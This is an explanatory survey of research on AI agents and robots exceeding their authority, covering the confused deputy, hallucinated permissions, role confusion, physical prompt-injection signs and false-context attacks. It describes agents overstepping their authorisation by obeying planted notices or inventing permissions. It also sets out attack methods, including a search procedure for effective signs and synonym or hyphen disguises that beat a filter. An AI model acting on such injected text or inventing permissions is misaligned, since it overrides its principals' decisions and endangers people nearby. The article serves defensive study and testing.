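# Testing whether AI agents and robots stay within their authority: prompt injection, context contamination and hallucinated permissions

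## What does it mean for an AI agent to have authority?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, step by step, until the task ends. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Software agents read email, issue refunds and edit code. Embodied agents move a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm, a drone or a delivery cart.

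An agent's authority is the set of actions that a person or system entitled to instruct it has permitted in a given situation and at a given time. Security researchers call that person or system the principal. A hospital robot's principal may be a nurse, a pharmacist or the hospital's scheduling system. Authority is usually narrower than ability. For example, an agent with access to a refund function can refund any customer, including those it has no permission to refund.

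### The agent loop

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a context. A tool is a software function, such as web search or access to a mailbox. The context is the model's input, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and every earlier tool call with its result. At each step, the agent software feeds the context to the model, which outputs either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the context and feeds the context back to the model.

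The model only proposes actions. Other software carries them out, so a check can block an action before it happens. The weak point is the input, because the user's request and a web page the agent fetched both reach the model as text. Developers can label the two differently, but nothing forces the model to follow the labels.

Robots run the same loop with more components. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides it into planning, translation, execution and feedback: the model breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps, a translation layer turns the steps into hardware commands, the motors run, and the sensors report the new state to the model. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) follows the data through one such design, a ground robot with a nearby server and a language model in the cloud. A component on the server assembles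 the model's input from the operator's instructions, descriptions of what the cameras see, stored notes from earlier steps, and the system's own safety rules. A sign on the wall therefore reaches the model as text in the same input as the operator's order. For this reason, the paper treats the model as an untrusted advisor and never assumes that the model's output is correct or within policy.

### Planners and vision-language-action models

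In that design the language model is a planner that outputs text or tool calls, such as "navigate, destination Station 103", and other components work out the motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics line is a prominent example, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its latest version in November. VLAs may output tokens that each stand for a small range of motion, vectors of continuous numbers such as joint torques or gripper velocities, or "chunks" that fix a whole run of future movements from a single observation (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*).

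A permission check can easily compare a planner's tool call with what the principal allowed, because the call has fields for the function, the object and the destination. A list of joint torques doesn't identify a package or a room. Software can still check the torques for geometry, and Li and colleagues describe filters that run about a hundred times a second and shift each command to the nearest one that avoids a collision. Such a filter might be able to enforce "Stay out of the east wing" as a boundary on a map. "Carry only the package for this patient" can't be expressed as a boundary, and Li and colleagues note that these filters cannot process task constraints of that sort. Monitors that use a second AI model to interpret the scene can process them, but they make only about one judgement a second.

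A VLA can't decline in words, so *HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for such models, implements refusal as a command for zero motion. Its judge gives a verdict at the start of the task and updates it about every twenty control steps. The wrapper applies that verdict mainly before the robot commits to the risky movement, because stopping later can be physically unstable.

Many robots combine the two kinds of model. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that developers can declare a VLA or a navigation interface as a tool for the planner to call. In the 2025 generation, the planner gave the VLA an instruction in ordinary language for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). This handover is the natural place for a permission check. A check there can refuse "put the blue box on the tray", but if it allows the instruction, it cannot detect which box the arm then picks up.

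### Capability, safety and authority

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for an authorisation check on robots, gives the example of a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks the robot to carry medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The mission permits the robot to use the public corridor, carry P1 and run its obstacle sensors. It does not permit the robot to enter private offices, record video, carry a different package or deliver to a different station. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The robot's language model treats the notice as an update to the mission and plans a route to 103. The route involves no collision, speeding or risky handling, but it leads to a station the mission does not permit.

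The robot is capable of driving to Station 103, and the drive is safe. But the drive is unauthorised, because the operator named Station 101 and a camera image does not give the robot permission to go elsewhere.

The paper writes the distinction as two conditions. Let s be the state of the robot and its surroundings, a an action, t the time and M the mission. Then:

- S(s, a) = 1 means that action a is safe in state s, according to whatever safety rules the engineers have encoded. Otherwise S(s, a) = 0.
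- Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M authorises in state s at time t. Action a is authorised when it belongs to that set, written a ∈ Π_M(s, t).

The detour is safe but unauthorised, since S(s, a) = 1 and a is not in Π_M(s, t). Driving on to Station 101 when a patient has just fallen in the corridor is authorised but unsafe. Capability is separate from both safety and authority, and concerns whether the robot can execute a in state s. A trip is authorised only if every action in it was authorised.

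The safety check S(s, a) does not include the mission M, so better collision avoidance cannot ensure that the robot stays within its authority. An engineer could add "deliver only to Station 101" to the safety rules, but that rule would be an authorisation check.

Whether an action is authorised also depends on s and t in the second condition. After 14:30, even the delivery to Station 101 is unauthorised. Collecting the package is permitted before pickup but may be forbidden after delivery.

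Whether the notice is true does not determine what the robot is authorised to do. Chepuri and Srivastava leave open whether it is genuine, malicious or outdated. If Station 101 has closed, the robot may stop, ask the operator, or accept a new mission that the operator has signed. Once the operator signs a mission naming Station 103, the same drive becomes authorised.

This can look pedantic. A sensible human porter would read the sign and walk to 103, and an agent that asks about every small thing is not much use. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an agent should infer helpful steps but not invent new authority, and that the line is hard to draw because useful tasks require planning and interpreting ambiguous requests. The hospital case is easy only because the mission states the destination. If the mission were "take this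 to the nurses", reasonable people could disagree about whether it authorized the robot to go to Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava deal with such ambiguity before the robot moves. In their system, a request to bring "the package" to "the office" becomes a mission only after the operator has confirmed which package and which office.

### The confused deputy

The hospital robot is a new instance of an old security problem, which Norm Hardy named in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code for a machine to run, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Administrators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't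 have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and debugging text replaced the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate power that someone without that power directs. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the administrators who had licensed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also pointed out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received the wider permission. Giving an existing agent one more tool can have the same effect.

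In the hospital, whoever taped up the notice cannot carry medicine through the corridor or choose where it goes. The robot can, and that person uses the robot's power through the notice. A language model is arguably a worse deputy than the compiler, because the compiler confined the user's influence to a file name, whereas any sentence in an agent's context may influence any argument of any call it makes.

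For software agents, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed for a given principal. A refund tool that accepts any correctly formatted account number leaves the second decision to the model. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely known kits for building agents, and found that all of them restrict the list of tools by default, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. The robot equivalent would be a system that confirms the robot may navigate but doesn't check the destination.

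### Three ways to reach the wrong station

Suppose the robot arrives at Station 103 with the package and nobody authorised the change. The cause could be any of the following.

The robot may have obeyed the notice because someone put an instruction where the camera would see it and the model treated it as an order. This is environmental prompt injection, and the instruction could also arrive through speech or a web page.

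In context contamination, the robot may have seen no notice and relied instead on a false record. Suppose its stored notes contain an entry that the operator moved the delivery to Station 103. Perhaps the entry was meant for yesterday's package, or another system wrote it to the wrong file. The entry doesn't give an order. The model may reason from it correctly, and the robot would have gone to the right place if the entry had been true.

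Alternatively, the context may have been accurate and free of tampering. The robot found a queue at Station 101, and the model produced a plan for Station 103, with the justification that staff would surely approve. That permission came from neither a principal nor an attacker. This is a hallucinated permission, and how often models produce them has to be measured directly.

This is a working division, and other researchers divide the problem differently. Chepuri and Srivastava use "provenance confusion" for any case in which environmental text, ordinary speech, retrieved documents or the model's own output is mistaken for an authenticated update, which covers parts of all three categories. *OverAct* (2026) uses "proactive over-authorization" for something close to the queue example, and *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that cross a boundary over several tool calls.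 Hallucinated permissions, which involve real tools and valid calls, are different from "tool hallucination", the term *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) uses for calls to tools that do not exist or calls to real tools with arguments they do not have.

Actual incidents also mix the causes. If the robot reads the notice on Monday, saves a summary and acts on it on Tuesday, the injection has turned into contamination. If the notice covers only the closure of Station 101 and the model picks 103 by itself, the action results from both a possibly false fact and an invented permission.

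A check that compares the destination with the mission refuses Station 103 whatever the cause. A tester has to distinguish the causes because each needs a different setup. Testing the robot with a sign means writing one, and testing it with a bad record means planting or leaving one. With a hallucinated permission, the tester has nothing to plant, and keeping attackers out of the building would not prevent it.

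### Misses, false alarms and attack success

A gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. If the gate lets the robot drive to Station 103 because of the notice, that is a miss, or false negative. If the operator has changed the mission to Station 103 and the gate stops the robot, that is a false alarm, or false positive.

The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and it depends heavily on which actions count as success. Suppose the notice is up for 100 trips, the planner proposes Station 103 on 40 of them, and the gate refuses 38 of those proposals. The attack success rate is 40% if a proposal counts and 2% if only an arrival counts. The gate's miss rate is 2 out of 40, or 5%. The other 60 trips don't test the gate, because it had nothing to refuse. To measure the false-alarm rate,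 a tester needs separate trips with a legitimate change of destination. If the gate blocks 3 of 100 such trips, the rate is 3%.

Published attack success rates differ in whether they count attempted or executed actions. Mellafe Zuvic counts attempts. Chepuri and Srivastava count executed actions in their headline measure and report the planner's compliance separately. In their 240 attack trials with two language models, the planners followed the injected change 109 times, and the gate refused all 109. The attack success rate is therefore 45% if attempts count and zero if only executed actions do. These trials did not involve a moving robot, and Chepuri and Srivastava leave integration with a simulator or a robot's control software to future work.

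A robot that never moves would also score zero on attack success, so Chepuri and Srivastava report how many legitimate missions the system accepts and how many it wrongly rejects.

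## How can text in the surroundings give a robot orders?

The notice outside Station 101 belongs to a family of attacks that began with software. In the first prompt injections, in 2022, users typed text that overrode a developer's instructions. A year later Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that someone other than the user can leave instructions in data that an application will later retrieve, and that the model may follow them. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, connect this attack to a 2021 finding that words overlaid on a picture could change how the image model CLIP classified it. A robot can face both problems at once, because its camera captures whatever text is in view.

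### One stream of text

Agent software labels each piece of the model's input with a role tag, which shows whether the text comes from the developer, the user, a tool, or the model's own earlier reasoning or answers. Developers train models to rank these roles, so a model should use a web page returned by a tool as information without following instructions in it. No software enforces this ranking, because the model receives tags and text together as one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text).

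Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify the speaker from the tags or from how the text sounds. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text, which contained no instructions, in each of five tags. Then they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the tag.

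They then ran the probe on real conversations with the wrong tags. Across four models, the probe assigned user-written text with a tool tag a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool text. In a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "the model's own reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when every line carried a user tag. Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for this effect, in which text that imitates a role acquires that role's authority.

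The probe's reading also predicts whether an attack works. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for a fixed command to upload a secret file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the command registered as user text. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Framings that simply claimed the text came from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5%. So a false statement about who is speaking changes how the model represents the text that follows.

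In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues attached forged reasoning, written in the style of the target model's own, to harmful requests, and the model complied 61% of the time. When they had another model reword the passages to keep the argument but remove the style, compliance fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument made little difference. These results are evidence against the alternative explanation that the model correctly identifies where the text came from but disregards the ranking, while the probe picks up something merely correlated with success.

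The four probed models were mid-sized, and the experiments used only text. The same mechanism should apply to a robot whose software first turns the camera view into a written description, like the ground robot of Nagaraja and colleagues, because the model receives the sign as text. Other robots pass the image straight to a vision-language model. A vision encoder converts the image into vectors in the same space as the operator's words, and the language model processes both together. Role confusion probably occurs there too, but this is an inference from the text experiments.

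### CHAI: searching for a sign that works

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a procedure for designing signs. Their attacker can put a sign where the vehicle's camera will see it, for instance on a rooftop they own or on a display they can wipe afterwards, but can't touch the vehicle, break into its software or alter the camera feed. Before the attack, they may use black-box access to the same model, which means they can query it and read its answers but can't see its internals.

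The attacker also knows the robot's task and the standing instructions that its developer gave the model. Burbano and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak. This knowledge is a considerable advantage because the attacker can pick words for the sign from the robot's own prompt.

Holding up a sign with an order on it often fails. In one driving scene with pedestrians on the crossing, two signs urging the car onward had no effect. When Burbano and colleagues changed one sign's colours but not its wording, the model output a command to go. They therefore search for effective wording and appearance together.

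Let I₁, …, Iₙ be pictures of the scene, p the robot's prompt, and f the model, so that f(p, I) is its decision when it sees picture I. Let π be a sign design, meaning a phrase and its appearance, and g(I, π) the picture with that sign added. If yᵢ is the decision the attacker wants for picture i, the search looks for the π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model gives the wanted decision and 0 otherwise. The best sign is simply the one that works on the most pictures. Summing over many pictures matters because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the drone or car will be when it looks.

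There are far too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages:

1. A language model proposes short commands. The software pastes each one onto the training pictures in plain, high-contrast colours, records which ones worked, and returns the record to the language model so that it can propose better ones. This produces a list of about ten phrases.
2. An optimiser draws random combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the ones that score best, and draws the next batch from combinations like them. Repeating this concentrates the search on designs that work.

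The mathematics also allows for font, size and position, but the experiments varied only the phrase and the colours.

The wording matters more than the colours, but both matter. When the drone ran on GPT-4o, the full method changed its choice of landing site in 73% of cases. Phrases from the list in plain colours changed it in 26%, and a phrase from outside the list in optimised colours changed it in 6%.

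Tuning a sign to many pictures also made it work more often on new ones, 71% of the time compared with 48% for signs tuned to a single picture. On the pictures used for tuning, the single-picture signs worked more often, 84% of the time compared with 73%.

Burbano and colleagues compare their method, CHAI, with SceneTAP, an earlier method that Cao, Xing and colleagues published in 2025. SceneTAP uses a vision-language model to choose a text and a position for one particular image, and it has no step for improving a design that fails. Burbano and colleagues adapted its published code to their tasks for the comparison. With GPT-4o, SceneTAP reached 6% on drone landing against CHAI's 73%, which is the basis for their claim of a tenfold improvement. On aerial tracking the gap was much smaller, 77% against 92%. SceneTAP was built to mislead models about the content of an image, so part of the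 gap may come from using it for a different purpose.

### What CHAI achieved

Burbano and colleagues attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weights InternVL2.5 8B, in four settings. A drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system that asks a model a chain of questions about six camera images, had to choose the car's next action. CloudTrack, a tracker for drones, had to find a police car. A small robot car had to stop for another robot car in its way.

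The best results the paper reports are 95.5% on aerial tracking, 81.8% on driving, 72.8% on drone landing, and at least 87% on the real vehicle. The tracking figure comes from the introduction, but the results table gives 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. The other three figures are for GPT-4o only.

An "up to" figure is the highest value across models and settings, so an operator can't use it to predict the result for a different model. The table below shows how often the model made the decision the attacker wanted, with and without the sign. The first three rows use pictures that were not used in the search, and the last two use printed signs.

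| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Averaged over the five rows, the signs worked 85% of the time on GPT-4o and 53% on InternVL. On the driving task, InternVL made the dangerous choice in a third of cases even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

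These rates count the model's decisions, so they are rates of attempted actions in the sense used earlier. For the robot car, Burbano and colleagues scored the commands the model gave for photographs of the scene under different lighting and with the obstacle in different positions. They also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone acted on the model's choice. The drone landed on the safer roof every time without the sign, but on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with it.

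Only some of the text in the three simulated tasks gives an order. In the driving task, as on the robot car, a sign tells the vehicle to move. In the landing task, a sign states that a roof is safe, and in the tracking task, the attacker puts the name of the police department on a civilian car. The last two are closer to context contamination, because they change what the robot takes to be true without commanding it to do anything. The false police label has the highest success rate in simulation. A rule against obeying signs wouldn't prevent that attack, and a drone looking for a patrol car has good reason to read the lettering on cars.

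### Ordinary notes on a table

CHAI uses an automated search to produce its signs, whereas Samarakoon and colleagues tested notes that anyone could write. They asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets, using photographs of a workspace where a printed note lay on the table below the baskets. The arm never moved. The 20 notes were of four kinds: generic labels, new sorting rules, messages presented as coming from the system or the operator, and direct contradictions of the command. Over 5,670 trials, including controls with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B.

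The notes worked more often when the operator's command was more explicit, although one would expect such a command to protect the robot. They worked 19% of the time on GPT-4o and 21% on Gemini when the operator named only the destination, and 32% and 41% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. A stated rule may give the note something to amend.

The reasons the models gave for their plans mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, according to a keyword search. With the robot car, GPT-4o likewise described the sign and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

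This doesn't quite fit with role confusion, in which the model loses track of where the text came from. Both can be true, since a model's stated reasons don't have to match its internal representation. But there may also be a simpler explanation, which is that the model recognises a sign as a sign and follows it because people usually follow signs.

### Orders with no operator, and the choice of place

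In the studies described so far, the robot already had a task and the text diverted it. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined what they call indirect environmental jailbreaks, in which the operator gives no instruction and text on a wall alone starts a harmful task. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse.

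Li, Kang and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot query the robot's model. A language model writes candidate texts, a stand-in model from the Qwen-VL family predicts how a robot would respond, and the attacker revises the text up to ten times. The researchers tested this in a household simulator by pasting the text into the camera frames. Six models produced plans for 3,957 malicious tasks, and GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. Overall, the attacks succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL-Plus, 59% against GPT-4o, 56% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32% against DeepSeek-VL2, 30% against GLM-4.5 and 21% against Claude 3.5.

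In a comparison of methods, they also gave a model the same unmodified harmful instructions in two ways. The instructions worked 29% of the time when typed directly and 57% of the time when placed in the scene. This is the opposite of what developers intend, since text on a wall should carry less weight than a request from the user. One possible explanation is that safety training has concentrated on typed requests.

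Text in the scene could also stop the robot from doing legitimate work. On ordinary household tasks, GPT-4o's rate of successful plans fell from 53% to 13%.

Attacks succeeded most often against the Qwen model here (75%) and least often against the Qwen model in the sorting study (5%). The two models are different versions, but the tests differ more, so neither number shows how easily Qwen obeys signs in general. Li, Kang and colleagues tuned their texts on a Qwen model and gave the robot no competing instruction. Samarakoon and colleagues used fixed notes that competed with an explicit command, and counted a success only if the plan named the item or basket that the note called for.

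Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, kept the text simple and searched for the best place to put it. Their method, PI3D, chooses the position and orientation of an object with writing on it, such as a whiteboard. It scores each placement as Y − 0.3V, where Y is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and V is how implausible the object looks there, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Placement made a large difference in virtual scenes. When GPT-5 chose placements to attack Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single suggestion worked 32.5% of the time along a robot's route, and the full search worked 61.5%. Li and Chen then had a person follow a model's written directions to place real objects in an office, a home and a suburban street. On 216 frames, some of them altered copies, the attack worked 55.8% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Success meant that the model described the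 scene wrongly, for instance as a library, and no robot acted on the description.

### An attacker who doesn't know the task

The attacker in CHAI knows the robot's prompt. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker without that advantage, who never sees the user's request and cannot query the deployed system but knows the system's name, which is often public.

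In a small demonstration, researchers told four chat assistants to assume a certain name and showed them pictures containing an order. All four followed the order when it used that name and ignored it when it used a different one. This fits with role confusion, since text that addresses the model by name sounds as if it came from a user.

The attacker generates about a hundred texts that contain the name, uses software to paste them into pictures at random sizes and angles, and selects the one that another vision model reads most reliably. The attacker then uses a further model to estimate which part of the scene draws the most attention, and puts the text there on an ordinary object such as a paper bag. Ling and colleagues tested this on a ground vehicle that sends camera images to a server, where a model picks the next movement. Across six models, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the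 time.

Their definition of success is loose. An attack succeeds if a chosen target word appears anywhere in the model's output, so an answer that merely quoted the sign could count. Li and Chen exclude such answers. The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Where the test ran | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a real workspace | The plan matches the note | 5% to 29% |
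| Li, Kang and colleagues | Simulated homes | A model judges that the attack succeeded | 21% to 75% |
| Li and Chen | Photographs of real places | The model misdescribes the scene | 52% to 56% |
| Ling and colleagues | Real ground vehicle | A target word appears in the output | 80% to 98% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Real robot car | The model tells the car to proceed | 42% to 93% |

Only the last two studies used a robot vehicle, and in both the published success rate measures the model's output. These two studies also put the most work into designing and selecting the text, and one has the loosest definition of success, so their high rates don't show that hardware makes the attack easier.

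### Distance, angle and blur

These attacks may depend on the camera getting a clear view of the text, which a moving robot often won't have. Ling and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They describe their attack as highly robust, but their results suggest that it depends heavily on distance. At one metre from the vehicle, the text worked 81% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. This fell to 50% to 89% at three metres and 5% to 36% at five metres.

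The camera angle mattered about as much. The success rate stayed between 53% and 82% when the camera was 45 degrees to the side of the text, but fell to between 3% and 31% at 60 degrees. Heavy blur from rough ground reduced the rate to between 25% and 55%. Darkness had little effect, with rates of 55% to 97% at night.

Seeing the text from an angle hindered the models more than it hindered people. Ten volunteers rated the legibility of text seen from 60 degrees at 3 out of 5, but at that angle the attack succeeded against GPT-4o only 12% of the time.

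Distance and angle weaken the attack, but the attacker has some control over both. A larger sign is legible from further away. Ling and colleagues also recommend placing the text along the vehicle's planned route, so that it appears larger as the vehicle approaches. A notice beside a hospital door is also on the robot's route, and the robot will pass within a metre or two of it. The attack is less of a threat to a robot that must commit to an action while the sign is still far away.

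Rain is a smaller obstacle. When Burbano and colleagues applied a digital rain filter to their pictures, the signs still worked on GPT-4o 72% of the time for landing and 80% for tracking.

A model's poor reading of text can also protect a robot, but less dependably. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates to its reading signs better than InternVL does. Ling and colleagues attribute Claude 3.5 Haiku's low rates, between 16% and 35% in simulation, to its weaker reading of text. Samarakoon and colleagues found that when GPT-4o resisted a note, it usually hadn't mentioned it, whereas Gemini tended to mention the note and reject it. If a robot is safe only because its model misses the sign, replacing that model with one that reads better may make the robot less safe.

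Better models may also be better at refusing. These five studies can't show which effect is stronger, because the newest models they attacked date from 2025.

Instructing the model to ignore text in the scene gives mixed results. In the sorting task, this prevented 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model. In Li and Chen's virtual scenes, a similar instruction reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 43% on GPT-4o-mini and from 63% to 49% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Blanking out all text before the image reaches the model stopped every attack in the sorting task, but the robot then can't read signs it should follow or check that it has arrived at Station 101.

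## How does false or outdated context change what an agent thinks it may do?

A false fact can mislead an agent without conflicting with the operator's instruction, unlike a notice that sends the robot to Station 103. Suppose the hospital's rule is "enter the room only if it is empty". The agent must check whether it is. If its context contains a false report that the room is empty, the agent will enter an occupied room while applying the rule correctly.

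In the notation used earlier, the authorised actions are Π_M(s, t), where s is the actual state. The agent has only an estimate of s, ŝ, built from sensor readings, notes and tool results, so it works out Π_M(ŝ, t). That set may contain "enter" when Π_M(s, t) does not, and a gate that reads the same ŝ will make the same mistake. The agent's record of the mission M can also be wrong, for example when the operator has withdrawn a permission but the context still contains it. Training a model to ignore orders in untrusted text fixes neither error, because there is no order to ignore.

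*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents that investigate security problems. It defines prompt injection as an attacker's instruction that competes with the task, and contamination as attacker-controlled material added to the agent's surroundings while the task stays the same. The two overlap when the planted material contains an instruction, for example in a tool's error message. A forged log entry that marks a problem as "remediated" contains no instruction, but it may still end an investigation. Context can also be contaminated without an attacker, by a faulty sensor, an old note or a careless summary.

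### Sensor readings turned into text

Many robots run on ROS 2, open-source software that lets a robot's components exchange messages on named channels. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested three routes by which input reaches a language model that controls a simulated wheeled robot: text in camera images, speech, and readings from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance.

The camera and speech routes carried orders, so these cases are prompt injection. The robot was supposed to go to zone A, and the injected order was to go to zone B instead. In 100 runs per phrasing, Llama 3.3 70B and the far smaller Gemma 3n followed the injected order every time, under all three phrasings. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed it when it openly cancelled the earlier order, but always did when it imitated a system message or a prompt template. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

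DeepSeek-V4-Flash obeyed the template phrasing in all of the first five runs but in only 61 of 100 runs. Dorzhiev counted the 15 of those 100 that timed out as failed attacks. The model obeyed in 72% of the runs that finished. In the speech tests, it obeyed in at least 29 of 30 runs per phrasing, even when the speech recogniser garbled the formatting. But the tests fed synthetic audio files directly to the recogniser and used generated images for the camera text, so they could not show the distance and angle effects that Ling and colleagues found.

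The LiDAR attack contaminates the model's context. The robot's software sorts 360 distance readings into eight directions, describes each as clear or close, and puts this description into the model's standing instructions as the current state. Dorzhiev's attacker published fake readings on the sensor's channel that showed an obstacle ahead, obstacles on every side, or obstacles on every side except ahead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model in this test, did what the attacker wanted in all 90 runs, turning left in the first case and stopping in the other two.

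That 100% depends almost entirely on the access the attacker is assumed to have. The attacker doesn't have to fool a physical sensor, but must be able to publish messages on the robot's internal network. ROS 2 lets anyone on the network do this unless the operator turns on authentication. Dorzhiev says the result is expected under this assumption and points out that the same attacker could command the motors directly. The model also had no second sensor to compare with the first, and a robot that kept driving when its sensors reported obstacles on all sides would be badly designed.

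Dorzhiev argues that the route is still worth studying because it is hard to notice. The model gives commands that would be right for the reported surroundings, so the logs look consistent, and a monitor that passes whatever the model endorses will pass them. This argument is sound and doesn't depend on the 100% figure. But the test leaves out the case that matters most for permissions. All the fake readings added obstacles, which made the robot stop or turn. Under a rule such as "enter only if the room is empty", the dangerous reading is one that hides a person who is there.

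Dorzhiev also built a filter for the camera and speech text, but it doesn't inspect the LiDAR route. Its first stage blocks messages that name both zones and sends those with listed words or suspicious formatting to a second language model. Dorzhiev tried 19 disguised messages 30 times each. In 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), the message got past the filter and redirected the robot.

The average is misleading because two messages account for all 58 successes. One used a synonym missing from the word list and worked 30 times out of 30. The other put hyphens between the letters of the command and worked 28 times. The first stage flagged neither message, so the second model never received them. An attacker who has found either disguise therefore succeeds almost every time.

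Some of the blocked messages gave no new order but contained a false claim, such as that the package had moved from zone A to zone B. The filter stopped them because they named both zones, so it would also stop an operator's true report of the same move. Dorzhiev found no false alarms in 20 harmless commands, but each command named only one zone and so couldn't have triggered the rule.

### The same goal as an order and as a fact

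*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a false fact works better than an order by giving planners the same attacker's goal in both forms. The planners read a text description of the surroundings with four parts: objects and their properties, the relations between objects, what the robot can do with each object at each stage, and feedback from earlier actions. In the false-fact form, the attacker can change entries that bear on the goal, for instance by listing an object at the wrong location, but the altered entries must all agree with one another. The attacker can't add an order, mention an object that isn't there, or change the user's instruction, the model or the robot's software.

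Liu and colleagues ran this attack in three simulators, two of household tasks and one of a robot arm. They counted only tasks that the agent completed without the attack. An attack succeeded at the planning level if the plan adopted the attacker's goal, for example picking up a tomato when the user had asked for bread. It succeeded at the execution level if the goal was true of the simulated world at the end. The averages over the three simulators were:

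| Model | Plan adopts the attacker's goal | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

Plans failed, for example, because an object was out of reach or the robot lacked a needed action. These failures are poor protection. The agents completed only 25% to 70% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model and simulator, so much of the gap probably reflects the robots' limited abilities and would close with better robots.

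In AI2-THOR, one of the household simulators, Qwen-3.6-Plus adopted the attacker's goal 6% of the time when it was given as an order and 100% of the time when it was given as false facts. The rates were 7% and 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, and 88% and 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two of the three models thus resisted most orders in the state text but often adopted the goal when given false facts. This is the best evidence that contamination needs to be tested separately from injected orders.

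The false facts had to look like ordinary records. The attack's planning-level success rate fell from 100% to 12.5% when Liu and colleagues stopped matching the false facts to the appropriate part of the robot's state description. It fell to 37.5% when they instead stopped requiring the altered entries to agree with each other. A robot that compares its state description with a source the attacker doesn't control might therefore catch many of these attacks, though Liu and colleagues leave such checks to future work.

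As in the LiDAR test, the attacker starts with access to the state description, and Liu and colleagues note that their rates don't measure how likely such access is. They also made a real humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer, but they wrote the state text by hand because the planner received no camera images. Physical objects can also supply false facts, as the sign that said a roof was safe did in the CHAI experiments.

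### Memory

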